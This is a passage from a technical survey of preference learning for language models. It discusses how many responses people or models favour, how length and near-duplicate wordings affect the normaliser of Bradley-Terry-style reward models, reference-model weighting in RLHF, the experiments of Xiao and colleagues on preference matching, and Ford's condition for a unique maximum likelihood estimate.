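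The networks also omit many good translations. Turning an independent human translation into the nearest one in the network took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, though about half of these edits were trivial, such as adding an optional "the" or replacing "that" with "this". Adding a third annotator changed these distances by no more than 1%, yet the median count for Arabic grew about 450-fold from two annotators to all of them. Most of the additional strings must therefore be new combinations of familiar variations, so a huge increase in the count may reflect very little new content.

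These figures are for acceptable responses, since nobody asked the annotators for a favourite. They also can't support B.1, because the networks contain no loops and each one therefore describes a finite set by design.

### What ratings reveal about favourites

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto or a product description. To measure preferences, they took 15 responses written by language models for each of 50 prompts and collected 25 human ratings of each response on a scale from 1 to 5, or 18,750 ratings in all. They also collected 25 judgements on each of ten pairs of responses per prompt, or 12,500 judgements.

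People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their judgments were spread almost evenly over all the options. But different responses to a prompt often had similar average ratings. So for open-ended requests, $D(x)$ probably has many members with similar probabilities. If a thousand responses are equally likely to be the favourite, each is the favourite at most 0.1% of the time.

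The data give no estimate of $K$, the size of $D(x)$. The annotators compared a few responses from models that tend to write alike, and these may not have included the best possible answer. Even if 25 people had each named a favourite from the whole response space, they would have named at most 25 different responses, however many $D(x)$ contains.

Jiang and colleagues compared the human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and found much less agreement on responses of similar quality and on those that divided the annotators. Small errors in these scores have large effects on $p(y|x)$. If people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one of them 2 points higher, the exponential formula makes it the favourite more than seven times as often as the other.

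### How many responses a model is likely to write

Another line of work counts the responses that a language model is likely to produce. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the *branching factor*. They start from the entropy of the model's distribution over responses of length $N$,

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \pi(y|x),$$

and define the effective number of responses as $e^H$. If a model chooses evenly among 1,000 responses, its effective number is 1,000. If the choice is uneven, the number is lower. The branching factor is $B = e^{H/N}$, which is the effective number of choices per token, and so $B^N$ gives back the effective number of responses.

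Yang and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt from Llama models. At each step they kept only the most probable tokens, which together made up 90% of the probability. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with *aligned models*, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and satisfy users. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as a response got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

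In one series of models writing stories, the branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example responses, and 2.17 after training on preferences, whether by DPO or by reinforcement learning. These differences compound with length. Over 100 tokens, the averages correspond to about $10^{61}$, $10^{37}$ and $10^{34}$ effective responses. Even very predictable text can have many effective responses if it is long enough. On science and engineering exam questions, with sampling that favoured probable tokens more strongly, one reasoning model had a branching factor of only 1.23, which still gives $10^{90}$ effective responses over 1,000 tokens.

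The effective number of responses can be far smaller than the size of the support. If a model gives one response half of its probability and spreads the other half evenly over $10^{40}$ others, the effective number is only $2 \times 10^{20}$. Without the 90% cutoff, the support would be infinite.

These numbers describe probable responses, which need not be good ones. They also depend on how the developers trained the model. In the solution to the RLHF problem, a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the model's probability on fewer responses even if human preferences stay the same. A branching factor close to 1 is therefore no evidence that people prefer only a few responses.

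### Counting meanings instead of strings

These numbers are counts of strings, many of which differ only trivially. A reader who has seen one of the $10^{11}$ translations of a sentence learns almost nothing from the others. NoveltyBench therefore counts *functional equivalence classes*. Two responses belong to different classes if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names stays in the same class.

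The number of classes depends heavily on the prompt. One prompt in the benchmark asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, so it has 20 sensible answers. Another asks for a capital city in Africa and has a few dozen. A third asks for a riddle, and the number of sensible answers has no obvious limit.

Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses from each of 20 models for 1,100 prompts, so the number of distinct classes per prompt could not exceed ten. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The small Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74, but many of its answers were poor. These models are now old. For 100 of the prompts, eight of the researchers each wrote an answer, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so the wider public would probably vary more. These results show which responses models are likely to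 produce and which ones people happen to write, but they don't measure which ones people prefer.

The numbers are much smaller when one counts meanings, as later work on metaphors shows. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported two main clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4%, and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. The effective number of comparisons, again based on entropy, was 6.23. Much of the less common imagery came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only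 one, the effective number was 1.86.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study collected no human metaphors for comparison. The narrow range describes what models write, but people might well have hundreds of different favourites.

### How near-duplicates distort the probabilities

The distinction between strings and meanings also affects the Infinite Preference Model itself, because its normaliser counts strings. Suppose a meaning has $m$ wordings, all with reward $r$. Together they have the weight

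$$m\, e^{r} = e^{\,r + \log m},$$

as if there were a single response with a reward higher by $\log m$. Ten wordings are worth a bonus of 2.3, and $10^{11}$ wordings are worth 25.3. A 24-word answer with $10^{11}$ wordings would therefore provide the favourite ten billion times as often as an equally good short answer with ten. If a meaning has infinitely many wordings with equal rewards, as the padded versions of a program do for someone who looks only at test results, its weight is infinite.

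Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" have equal rewards, the exponential formula gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" with the same reward gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, so "dog" becomes less likely only because cats have a second name. This happens because Luce's Choice Axiom keeps the odds between two options constant when other options are added, a property that economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

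Xu and colleagues instead describe a population of dog lovers and cat lovers, each indifferent among the answers in their own category. If the two groups are equally common, "dog" keeps its probability of 1/2, while "cat" and "feline" get 1/4 each.

Xu and colleagues also tested for the problem on real text. When asked whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 tends to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. If most annotators prefer the informative style and see one answer of each kind, the standard method learns a higher reward for GPT-4's answers. They then put one answer from GPT-3.5 next to three from GPT-4. A large majority still chose an answer from GPT-4, but the learned reward was higher for GPT-3.5's answers.

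For example, suppose 70% of people prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three informative answers, while the other 30% pick the short answer. Each informative answer then gets 23.3% of the choices. To match those shares, the exponential formula has to give the short answer a reward 0.25 higher than each informative answer.

Xu and colleagues find that the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary training on pairs, where each comparison has room for few near-duplicates. In the Infinite Preference Model, every wording competes at once, so the flaw has its full effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) makes the remedy a requirement for reward learning. It adapts a condition from voting theory that adding duplicates of a candidate should not change the outcome. For language models, adding a near-copy of a response, such as one with an adjective replaced by a synonym, should not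 significantly change the learned reward.

One could go further and apply the exponential formula to meanings, then divide each meaning's probability among its wordings. B.1 would become the claim that people prefer only finitely many meanings. This is weaker than the original claim, because finitely many strings can express only finitely many meanings, but one meaning can have infinitely many wordings. The padded versions of a program would no longer risk making the sum diverge, provided that each version's share of their meaning's probability shrank as the versions got longer.

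Meanings have no sharp boundaries. A long series of tiny edits can turn one story into a completely different one, even if no single edit seems to change the meaning. To settle such cases, Zhang and colleagues' program compares each new response with one random member of every existing class and puts it in the first class that matches. The classes can therefore depend on the order in which the responses arrive. The classifier that makes these comparisons agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

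### A fixed response set in practice

Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggested short replies to emails, used a finite response set by design. Its neural network could assign a probability to any reply, but the system offered only replies from a list (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016, *Smart Reply*). The researchers built the list from a few million of the most frequent sentences in users' emails, with personal details removed. Some common replies were unsuitable, such as "your the best!" and "Leave me alone", so replies had to pass further checks, including some by human raters, to make the final list.

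Here too, many different strings had the same meaning. The network's top candidates for answering a meeting invitation included "Yes, I'll be there.", "Yes, I will be there." and "I'll be there!". Kannan and colleagues grouped the replies by intent and never showed two with the same intent. Without the measures for variety, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often. On a typical day the system suggested 12,900 different replies with 376 different intents. Users picked about 32% of these replies and 83% of the intents at least once.

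The usage figures measure preference, but only among three suggestions and the option of typing something else. At the time, the feature helped write 10% of all replies sent from the mobile version of Google's Inbox app. A few thousand strings were evidently enough for many everyday emails.

That success depended on a separate network that selected emails suitable for a short reply and let through only about 11% of messages. The network was meant to exclude open-ended questions, for which a small preferred set is least plausible. Even short replies varied greatly. In a sample of 10 million replies of at most ten tokens, more than 40% occurred only once. Kannan and colleagues expected their list to keep growing, and a list that grows without end is not evidence for a finite $D(x)$, even if it is finite on any given day.

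### A theory that assumes infinitely many valid strings

Another branch of theory seems to make the opposite assumption. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the setting of that name, in which a language is a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language and has not already appeared among the adversary's examples.

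Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because work going back to the 1960s had shown that *identifying* the secret language is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. The algorithm avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to cover the whole language. It may restrict its output to an ever thinner part of the language, where the strings it produces are sure to be valid.

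The theory has to assume that every language on the list is infinite, because the algorithm must keep producing unseen strings forever and a finite language would run out of them. Butoi and Cotterell, who study how many examples an algorithm needs, keep this assumption.

Even when all the languages are infinite, a finite overlap between them can cause problems. For example, two candidates might share all strings of up to ten letters, but beyond that length the first contains only strings of *a*'s and the second only strings of *b*'s. An adversary can reveal all the short strings before any long one. The algorithm then has no new string that is certain to be valid, since a long string of *a*'s is wrong if the secret language is the second. Butoi and Cotterell use the more general fact that the largest finite overlap between candidate languages determines how many examples the algorithm may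 need. The number of strings up to a given length matters because it limits how large a finite overlap can be.

This theory does not conflict with B.1. A string either belongs to the secret language or does not, and no valid string is better than another, so a valid string corresponds to an acceptable answer, not necessarily a favourite. An infinite set of acceptable answers can contain a finite set of favourites. The tasks also differ, because generation in the limit requires a new string at every step, while a model trained by reward learning may give the same excellent answer each time someone asks the same question.

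## Other ways to make the probabilities add up to one

The set of preferred responses can be infinite as long as the weights $e^{r(x,y)}$ have a finite sum. B.1 guarantees this by setting all but finitely many weights to zero, which is a stronger restriction than necessary. One can also cap the length of responses, let rewards fall with length, weight each response by its probability under the reference model, or exclude responses that the reference model is very unlikely to produce.

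### A cap on length

The simplest option is to cap the length of responses. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines the response space as all token sequences up to a maximum length. The normalizing sum then has finitely many terms, so it is finite for any finite rewards, and no response needs a reward of minus infinity.

However, the cap itself affects the probabilities. Suppose all gibberish has the same low reward. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that reward has to drop by another $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$ for each token added to the cap, or the total weight of gibberish grows. For all gibberish combined to have no more weight than one good answer, its reward must be about 11,760 points below that answer's under a cap of 1,000 tokens, and about 23,520 below under a cap of 2,000. The required gap therefore depends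 on a software setting that surely doesn't affect people's opinion of gibberish.

A cap also does little to make learning feasible. Barreto and colleagues want to predict the choices of individual users, and they bound the error of a predictor learned from data. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors it takes to approximate every candidate to within some accuracy $a$. They show that this number is at most

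$$(1/a)^{|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of users, prompts and responses. The last is squared because each prediction concerns a pair of responses. With one user, one prompt and the $10^{5107}$ responses that a cap of 1,000 tokens allows, the exponent is about $10^{10214}$. That is finite, but no dataset could make such a guarantee useful. Barreto and colleagues point out that assumptions about the predictors give tighter bounds. Their own method assumes that each user's reward is a weighted combination of features that it learns from many users.

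### Rewards that fall with length

Without a cap, the sum can still be finite if long responses have low enough rewards. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and let the reward be minus the length. There are $2^n$ responses of length $n$, each with weight $e^{-n}$, so the sum is

$$1 + \frac{2}{e} + \Big(\frac{2}{e}\Big)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2/e} \approx 3.78.$$

The empty response is then the favourite 26% of the time and each one-token response about 10% of the time. Every longer response has a smaller but positive chance of being the favourite, so the preferred set is infinite, and the model is still well defined.

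This works only because 2 is less than $e$. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the reward falls by $c$ per token, the total weight of the responses of each length is $Ve^{-c}$ times the total for responses one token shorter, so the sum is finite only if $c > \ln V$. For 128,000 tokens, $c$ has to exceed about 11.8. If $c$ is 12, the Bradley-Terry model implies that people would prefer an answer to an equally good one that is one token longer with odds of about 163,000 to 1, which is a stronger preference for brevity than anyone has.

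The condition is less severe than it looks, because only the total weight at each length matters and most of the penalty can fall on gibberish. Dreyer and Marcu's translation counts came to about three acceptable choices per word. If sensible responses multiply at that rate, their rewards need to fall by only slightly more than $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ per word, provided that the rewards of all other strings fall much faster. That is still a large penalty, since over ten words it comes to 11 points, or odds of 60,000 to 1 against the longer of two otherwise equal answers.

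In practice, however, when language models act as judges, their rewards usually grow with the length of the response, as Malladi (2024) notes in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*. For some models the growth is linear, according to work by Singhal and colleagues that Malladi cites.

### Weighting by the reference model

One familiar score, the log-probability of a response under a language model, does fall with length at a suitable rate. The probabilities of all finite responses add up to at most one, so a reward of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ would give weights that also add up to at most one. A natural next token with probability 1/2 would lower the reward by 0.69, and a senseless one with probability one in a million would lower it by 13.8.

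Adding $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a response's reward multiplies its weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The normaliser of the usual RLHF objective, $Z(x)$, weights responses this way. As noted earlier, $Z(x)$ is finite whenever rewards have an upper limit, even if they have no lower limit and infinitely many responses have positive probability. The standard objective therefore does not need the finite-support assumption.

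The number of gibberish strings no longer matters either. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish 1% of the time, every gibberish string has reward −50, and $\beta = 1$. The total weight of gibberish is then $0.01\,e^{-50}$, about $2 \times 10^{-24}$, whether there are $10^{47}$ such strings or infinitely many. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, accordingly lists making the optimisation problem well-posed as one purpose of the KL penalty.

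The total is "at most" one because a language model may never stop writing. Suppose the chance of stopping after the $n$th token is $1/(n+1)^2$. The model then goes on forever with probability 1/2, and the probabilities of all the finite responses add up to 1/2. Malladi stresses that a model can lose a lot of probability to endless strings this way, even if each string has only a tiny probability. This is harmless for the normaliser, since it only makes the weights smaller.

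Some relatives of DPO drop the reference model. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* treats SLiC-HF, CPO and SimPO as giving every response the same weight. These methods train on pairs, where the normaliser cancels, so any divergence goes unnoticed during training. But a reward and a constant weight do not by themselves define a distribution over the whole response space. That again requires a cap on response length, a reward that falls with length, or a finite preferred set.

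### When longer answers score higher

Reference weighting can fail if rewards have no upper limit. Malladi criticises the appendix of the DPO paper for glossing over this, and argues that the normaliser may not exist unless one limits the length of responses or assumes that the reward decays with length. Decay is not necessary, since the sum is finite whenever rewards have an upper limit. Rewards can even grow with length, at a rate limited by how quickly long responses become improbable.

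Suppose the reference model stops with probability $s = 1/300$ after each token, so that its responses have 300 tokens on average, and suppose the reward grows by $g$ per token. A response has length $n$ with probability $s(1-s)^{n-1}$, which gives

$$Z(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} s\,(1-s)^{n-1} e^{gn/\beta}.$$

Each term is $(1-s)\,e^{g/\beta}$ times the one before it. The sum is finite only if this ratio is less than one, that is, if

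$$\frac{g}{\beta} < -\ln(1-s) \approx 0.0033.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward may grow by at most 0.033 per 100 tokens. If it grows by 0.1 per 100 tokens, the Bradley-Terry model implies that people choose an answer 52.5% of the time over one that is 100 tokens shorter but otherwise equal. An annotator would hardly notice this bias, but the growth rate is three times the limit, so the sum diverges. The objective then has no maximum, because a model can always improve its score by writing longer answers.

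A cap on response length makes the sum finite again but doesn't remove the problem. With a cap of 1,000 tokens in the example, about 1.5% of the reference model's responses end within 100 tokens of the cap, compared with 49% of the optimal trained model's. Without a cap, responses get much longer even before the sum diverges. At $g/\beta = 0.003$, just inside the limit, their average length is about 2,950 tokens instead of 300.

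In this example, the probabilities can still be made to add up to one if the reward grows more slowly than linearly with length. If the reward grows with the logarithm of the length, its exponential grows only as a power of the length, and the geometric fall in the reference probabilities eventually outpaces it. With a reference model that had a fatter tail of long responses, the reward would have to grow more slowly for the sum to stay finite.

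Malladi's remedy is to divide by length. If a model's reward is the response's length times some quality per token, averaging over tokens removes the length bias, and one can train on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO uses an objective of this kind. Malladi admits working backwards from the method to its justification. If the sum keeps the reference weights, dividing by length turns a reward of $g$ per token into a constant, so $Z(x)$ is finite for every $\beta$. The sum is infinite without those weights, because infinitely many responses have an average score above some floor.

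One can also subtract a penalty of $\delta$ per token, as R-DPO does. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* describes R-DPO as DPO with an additional weight that is exponential in length. In the example, the condition becomes $g - \delta < 0.0033\,\beta$, so a penalty equal to the growth rate $g$ is always enough, and a somewhat smaller one also works.

### Choosing from an infinite menu

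Economists have a similar problem when people choose from a continuum, such as a time to leave for work. The *continuous logit* model makes the probability density of choosing time $t$ proportional to $e^{v(t)}$, where $v(t)$ is the value of leaving then. Over a single day, the integral of $e^{v(t)}$ is finite for any reasonable $v$, but over unlimited time it is finite only if $v$ falls far enough. Giving every instant a separate noise term would not justify the model, for the same reason that this approach fails with infinitely many strings. Resnick and Roy, and later Dagsvik, developed random-utility models for such choices in the early 1990s. These models need a measure on the options, which determines how many chances each region of the menu has to produce a high noise draw.

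The reference model can supply such a measure for responses. Imagine that someone reads $N$ responses drawn from the reference model and picks the one with the highest utility, where each draw gets its own Gumbel noise, multiplied by $\beta$. If response $y$ occurs $n_y$ times in the sample, the probability of picking one of its copies is

$$\frac{n_y\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} n_{y'}\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

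As $N$ grows, the share $n_y/N$ approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. If $Z(x)$ is finite, the expression approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is the solution to the RLHF problem. So the optimal trained model chooses like a person who judges noisily and picks from a very large pile of the reference model's drafts. A common draft appears in the pile many times and so has many chances to be picked, while a string that the reference model writes once in $10^{60}$ attempts has almost none.

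If $Z(x)$ is infinite, the choice does not converge as the sample grows. Larger samples contain longer responses, and in Malladi's case the favourite tends to get longer too.

This is a workable theory of choice over an infinite set, but it answers a different question from the Infinite Preference Model. There, the odds between two responses match those of a direct comparison. With reference weights, they don't:

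$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\; e^{(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))/\beta}.$$

### The influence of the reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this discrepancy as a serious flaw. Even with a perfect reward, a good response that is rare under the reference model can stay rare. In the earlier example, training raised its probability only from 1% to 2.7%. As the reference probability approaches zero, the trained probability does too, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case *preference collapse* and worry that it erases minority opinions on questions that have no single correct answer.

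To see how common it is, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and computed how the reference model divides its probability between the two. One response usually got nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They are not sure of the exact cause but suspect differences in length, because the probability of a response shrinks with every token.

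If length is the cause, the result is less alarming than it sounds. A model asked to suggest a drink might pick tea half the time, always in the same sentence, and coffee half the time, in any of a million equally likely sentences. The tea sentence is then a million times as probable as any one coffee sentence, even though the model suggests each drink equally often. So near-certainty about pairs of strings doesn't show that a minority view has disappeared. To check that, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each view.

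Xiao and colleagues propose to replace the KL penalty with one that makes the trained model *preference matching*. At the optimum, it should write each response with exactly the probability $p(y|x)$ that the Infinite Preference Model gives it. Let $R(\pi)$ be a term that depends only on the probability of the response and that training adds to the reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at the desired optimum leads to the differential equation

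$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

and its solutions are $R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The constants make no difference. $C_1$ adds the same amount for every model, and the average of $C_2/\pi$ is $C_2$ times the number of responses. That last step needs a finite response space, since in an infinite one the term would be infinite unless $C_2 = 0$. What remains is the average of $-\log \pi$, the entropy of the model. Training then maximises expected reward plus entropy, with no reference model.

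### What happened without restrictions

Xiao and colleagues tried this on two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20% of the data to train on example responses, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They measured the quality of the text by its *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to an even choice among seven tokens at each step, and lower values generally indicate more natural text.

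In the May 2024 version of the paper, OPT-1.3B no longer wrote natural-sounding sentences after preference-matching training, and its perplexity was 2343.56, compared with about 7.2 after standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B deteriorated much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 after preference-matching training and 5.48 after standard RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues suspect two causes. The number of possible responses is enormous and nearly all of them are meaningless, and the reward model may score meaningless text inaccurately because it has never seen any. If inaccurate scores were the only cause, a better reward model would solve the problem.

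Judging from the objective, the size of the space seems to be enough to cause the failure. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. Text made of 256 random tokens has an entropy of $256 \times \ln 50{,}272 \approx 2{,}771$, while fluent text with a perplexity of 7 has roughly $256 \times \ln 7 \approx 498$. Switching from fluent text to random tokens therefore raises the entropy by about 2,270. The switch would lower the objective only if the reward model scored random text below fluent text by more than that amount.

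Training on comparisons cannot make the reward model do that. Once the gap between a good answer and gibberish reaches 10, the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that the good answer wins 99.995% of the time, so widening the gap further reduces the training loss by less than 0.00005. Even a reward model that correctly ranks all gibberish at the bottom would still lead to gibberish under this objective. Standard RLHF produces readable text because the reference weights keep the model away from gibberish.

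Size can't explain why the two models fared so differently, though. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens, so random text of the same length has an entropy of about 2,656, nearly as much as for OPT-1.3B. The best policy for Llama under this objective is therefore also close to random text, and training evidently stopped far from it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, so a fluent model is trained on gibberish only if it gradually drifts into producing it. A reward model that gives much lower scores to the first garbled phrases could delay that drift for a long time. Reward quality could plausibly matter in this way, but the experiment does not test it. One could test it by giving both models the same fixed, low reward for garbled text, or by varying the length limit with the reward model unchanged.

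### Leaving out improbable responses

To fix the failure, Xiao and colleagues restrict preference matching to a set of regular responses,

$$\mathcal M(x) = \{y : \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

This set is always finite. Each member has a reference probability of at least $\alpha$, and the probabilities add up to at most one, so there are at most $1/\alpha$ members. A threshold of 0.001 allows at most 1,000 responses. The restriction amounts to B.1 with an explicit preferred set, except that a language model rather than people determines which responses belong to it.

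A threshold on a response's total probability is a crude test of quality. Suppose natural text has a typical token probability of 1/5. A typical response of 140 tokens then has a probability of about $10^{-98}$, so the threshold must be about that low to admit it. That threshold still excludes typical responses that are much longer, however good they are, but it admits a nonsense string of ten tokens with a probability of one in a million each, because the string's total probability is $10^{-60}$.

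Xiao and colleagues allow responses outside $\mathcal M(x)$, because ruling them all out would add so many constraints that the problem would be hard to optimise. Their objective adds $-\log \pi$ to the reward for responses in $\mathcal M(x)$ and the ordinary penalty term, $-\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for all others. The optimal model then gives a response the weight $e^{r}$ if it is in $\mathcal M(x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ if it is not. If rewards have an upper limit, the total weight is finite, since $\mathcal M(x)$ contains at most $1/\alpha$ responses and the reference probabilities of the others sum to at most one. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of $\mathcal M(x)$, the odds between responses in it match those of the Bradley-Terry model.

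They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As a measure of success, they generated two responses to each test prompt, computed how the trained model and the reward model each divide their probability between the two, and averaged the KL divergence between the divisions. Lower is better. With $\beta = 1$, the value their theory calls for, they found:

| Model | Training | Divergence | Perplexity | Length in tokens |
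|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| | $\alpha = 0.3$ | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard RLHF | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 |
| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 |
| | $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.97 | 7.94 | 257 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.10 | 20.82 | 256 |

The restriction clearly fixed OPT-1.3B, whose perplexity had been above 2,300. It also brought both models closer to the reward model's preferences. Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 29% and 41%, the largest for each model across three values of $\beta$. At the other values, the improvements range from 13% to 26% with the best threshold for each $\beta$. The match is still poor. A model would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave a response that the reward model would choose 21% of the time.

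Xiao and colleagues compute log-probabilities token by token, and they most likely applied the threshold to individual tokens too. A response of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about $10^{-70}$, so if the threshold applied to whole responses, practically none would reach 0.1, and the objective would reduce to standard RLHF at every threshold. But the results vary strongly with $\alpha$.

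In that case the set is no longer guaranteed to be finite. At most $1/\alpha$ tokens can pass at each step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ up to $10^n$ responses of length $n$ consist entirely of passing tokens, and there are infinitely many across all lengths. The objective would also favour long answers. Compared with standard RLHF at $\beta = 1$, each passing token adds a bonus of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can be as high as 2.3 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.69 when $\alpha = 0.5$. This is Malladi's problem again, except that the growth comes from the penalty instead of the reward. It would explain why the responses more than doubled in length and why so many average lengths are close to 256 tokens, where a length limit probably cut the responses off.

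The longer responses may also explain part of the improvement in divergence. By Xiao and colleagues' reasoning, differences in length are a likely reason why one of two responses gets nearly all the probability. If almost every response reaches the same length limit, those differences disappear, and the probabilities become more even whether or not the model has learned more about people's preferences.

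The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania's DBEI department. In the 2024 version, Xiao and colleagues call their use of the reference model to judge naturalness "somewhat arbitrary" and expect a more principled rule to work better.

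## When comparisons determine the reward uniquely

A preference model whose probabilities add up to one is still of little use if very different rewards explain the same choices equally well, because training may then end at any of them. Hong and colleagues consider this the main weakness of DPO. The Bradley-Terry model does not always have a unique maximum likelihood estimate, and they argue that their Infinite Preference Model always does.

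### Ford's condition

For a finite set of items, L. R. Ford found the condition for a unique MLE in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why this is necessary. If no item in one group has been compared with an item in the other, there is no basis for comparing the groups. If items have been compared across the groups but the same group won every time, raising all of its rewards always makes the data more probable, so no finite rewards are best.

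Hunter also restates the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if every item can be reached from every other by following arrows. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the arrows form a loop, and the MLE gives all three items the same reward. If A had beaten C instead, no arrow would lead to A, and the likelihood would keep increasing as A's reward went to infinity.

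Ford's condition is enough to make the best-fitting rewards finite, because under it very spread-out rewards make the data very improbable. Suppose there are $n$ items, and the highest and lowest rewards differ by $s$. If we sort the items by reward, at least one pair of neighbours differs by at least $s/(n-1)$. By Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten some item above it, and the probability of this result under the model is less than $e^{-s/(n-1)}$, which approaches zero as $s$ grows.

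The rewards that maximize the likelihood are also unique, up to an added constant. The log-likelihood is strictly concave in the reward gap of every compared pair. If two sets of rewards both maximized the likelihood, their average would have a higher likelihood, unless the two sets had the same gap for every compared pair. Since chains of comparisons link all the items, two sets with the same gaps can differ only by a constant. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for example by giving one item a set value or by fixing the sum of the rewards, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes.

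Preference data for language models usually violate Ford's condition within each prompt. If a prompt has one pair of responses and one verdict, the chosen response has never lost. The condition also fails when a judge ranks four responses consistently, because the best one never loses. If every response had its own freely adjustable reward, training would push the gaps between rewards towards infinity. In practice, all prompts share one set of parameters, which can keep the gaps finite.

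### As the number of items grows

In the classical theory, the set of items stays fixed while the number of comparisons per pair grows. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, studied the case where the number of comparisons per pair is fixed and the number of items goes to infinity. They proved that the MLE still converges to the true rewards. This is not obvious, because each new item adds a parameter, and the MLE can fail to converge to the truth when the number of parameters grows with the amount of data, as in the Neyman-Scott problem. In Simons and Yao's setting, however, each new item is compared with all the existing ones, so the evidence about every item keeps growing.

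When there are many items, most pairs are never compared. In the top division of American college football, for example, a team plays at most 14 others in a regular season (*Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, 2025). *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that each pair is compared with a probability $p_n$ that may shrink as the number of items $n$ grows. If $p_n$ is below $\log n / n$, some items will probably have no link to the rest, in which case there is no unique MLE. If $p_n$ is at least $(\log n)^3/n$ and the gap between the best and worst rewards stays bounded, the MLE converges uniformly across items.

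In simulations with 1,000 to 15,000 equally good items, Han and colleagues set $p_n$ to $\log n/n$, which gave each item seven to ten comparisons on average. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size, and none had an MLE.

The problem gets worse when items differ greatly in quality, because the best ones may never lose. The following table shows how often Ford's condition failed in simulated datasets with 500 items:

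| Comparisons per item | All rewards equal | Best and worst 3.1 apart | Best and worst 6.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 | 1.0% | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| About 56 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 499 (every pair) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

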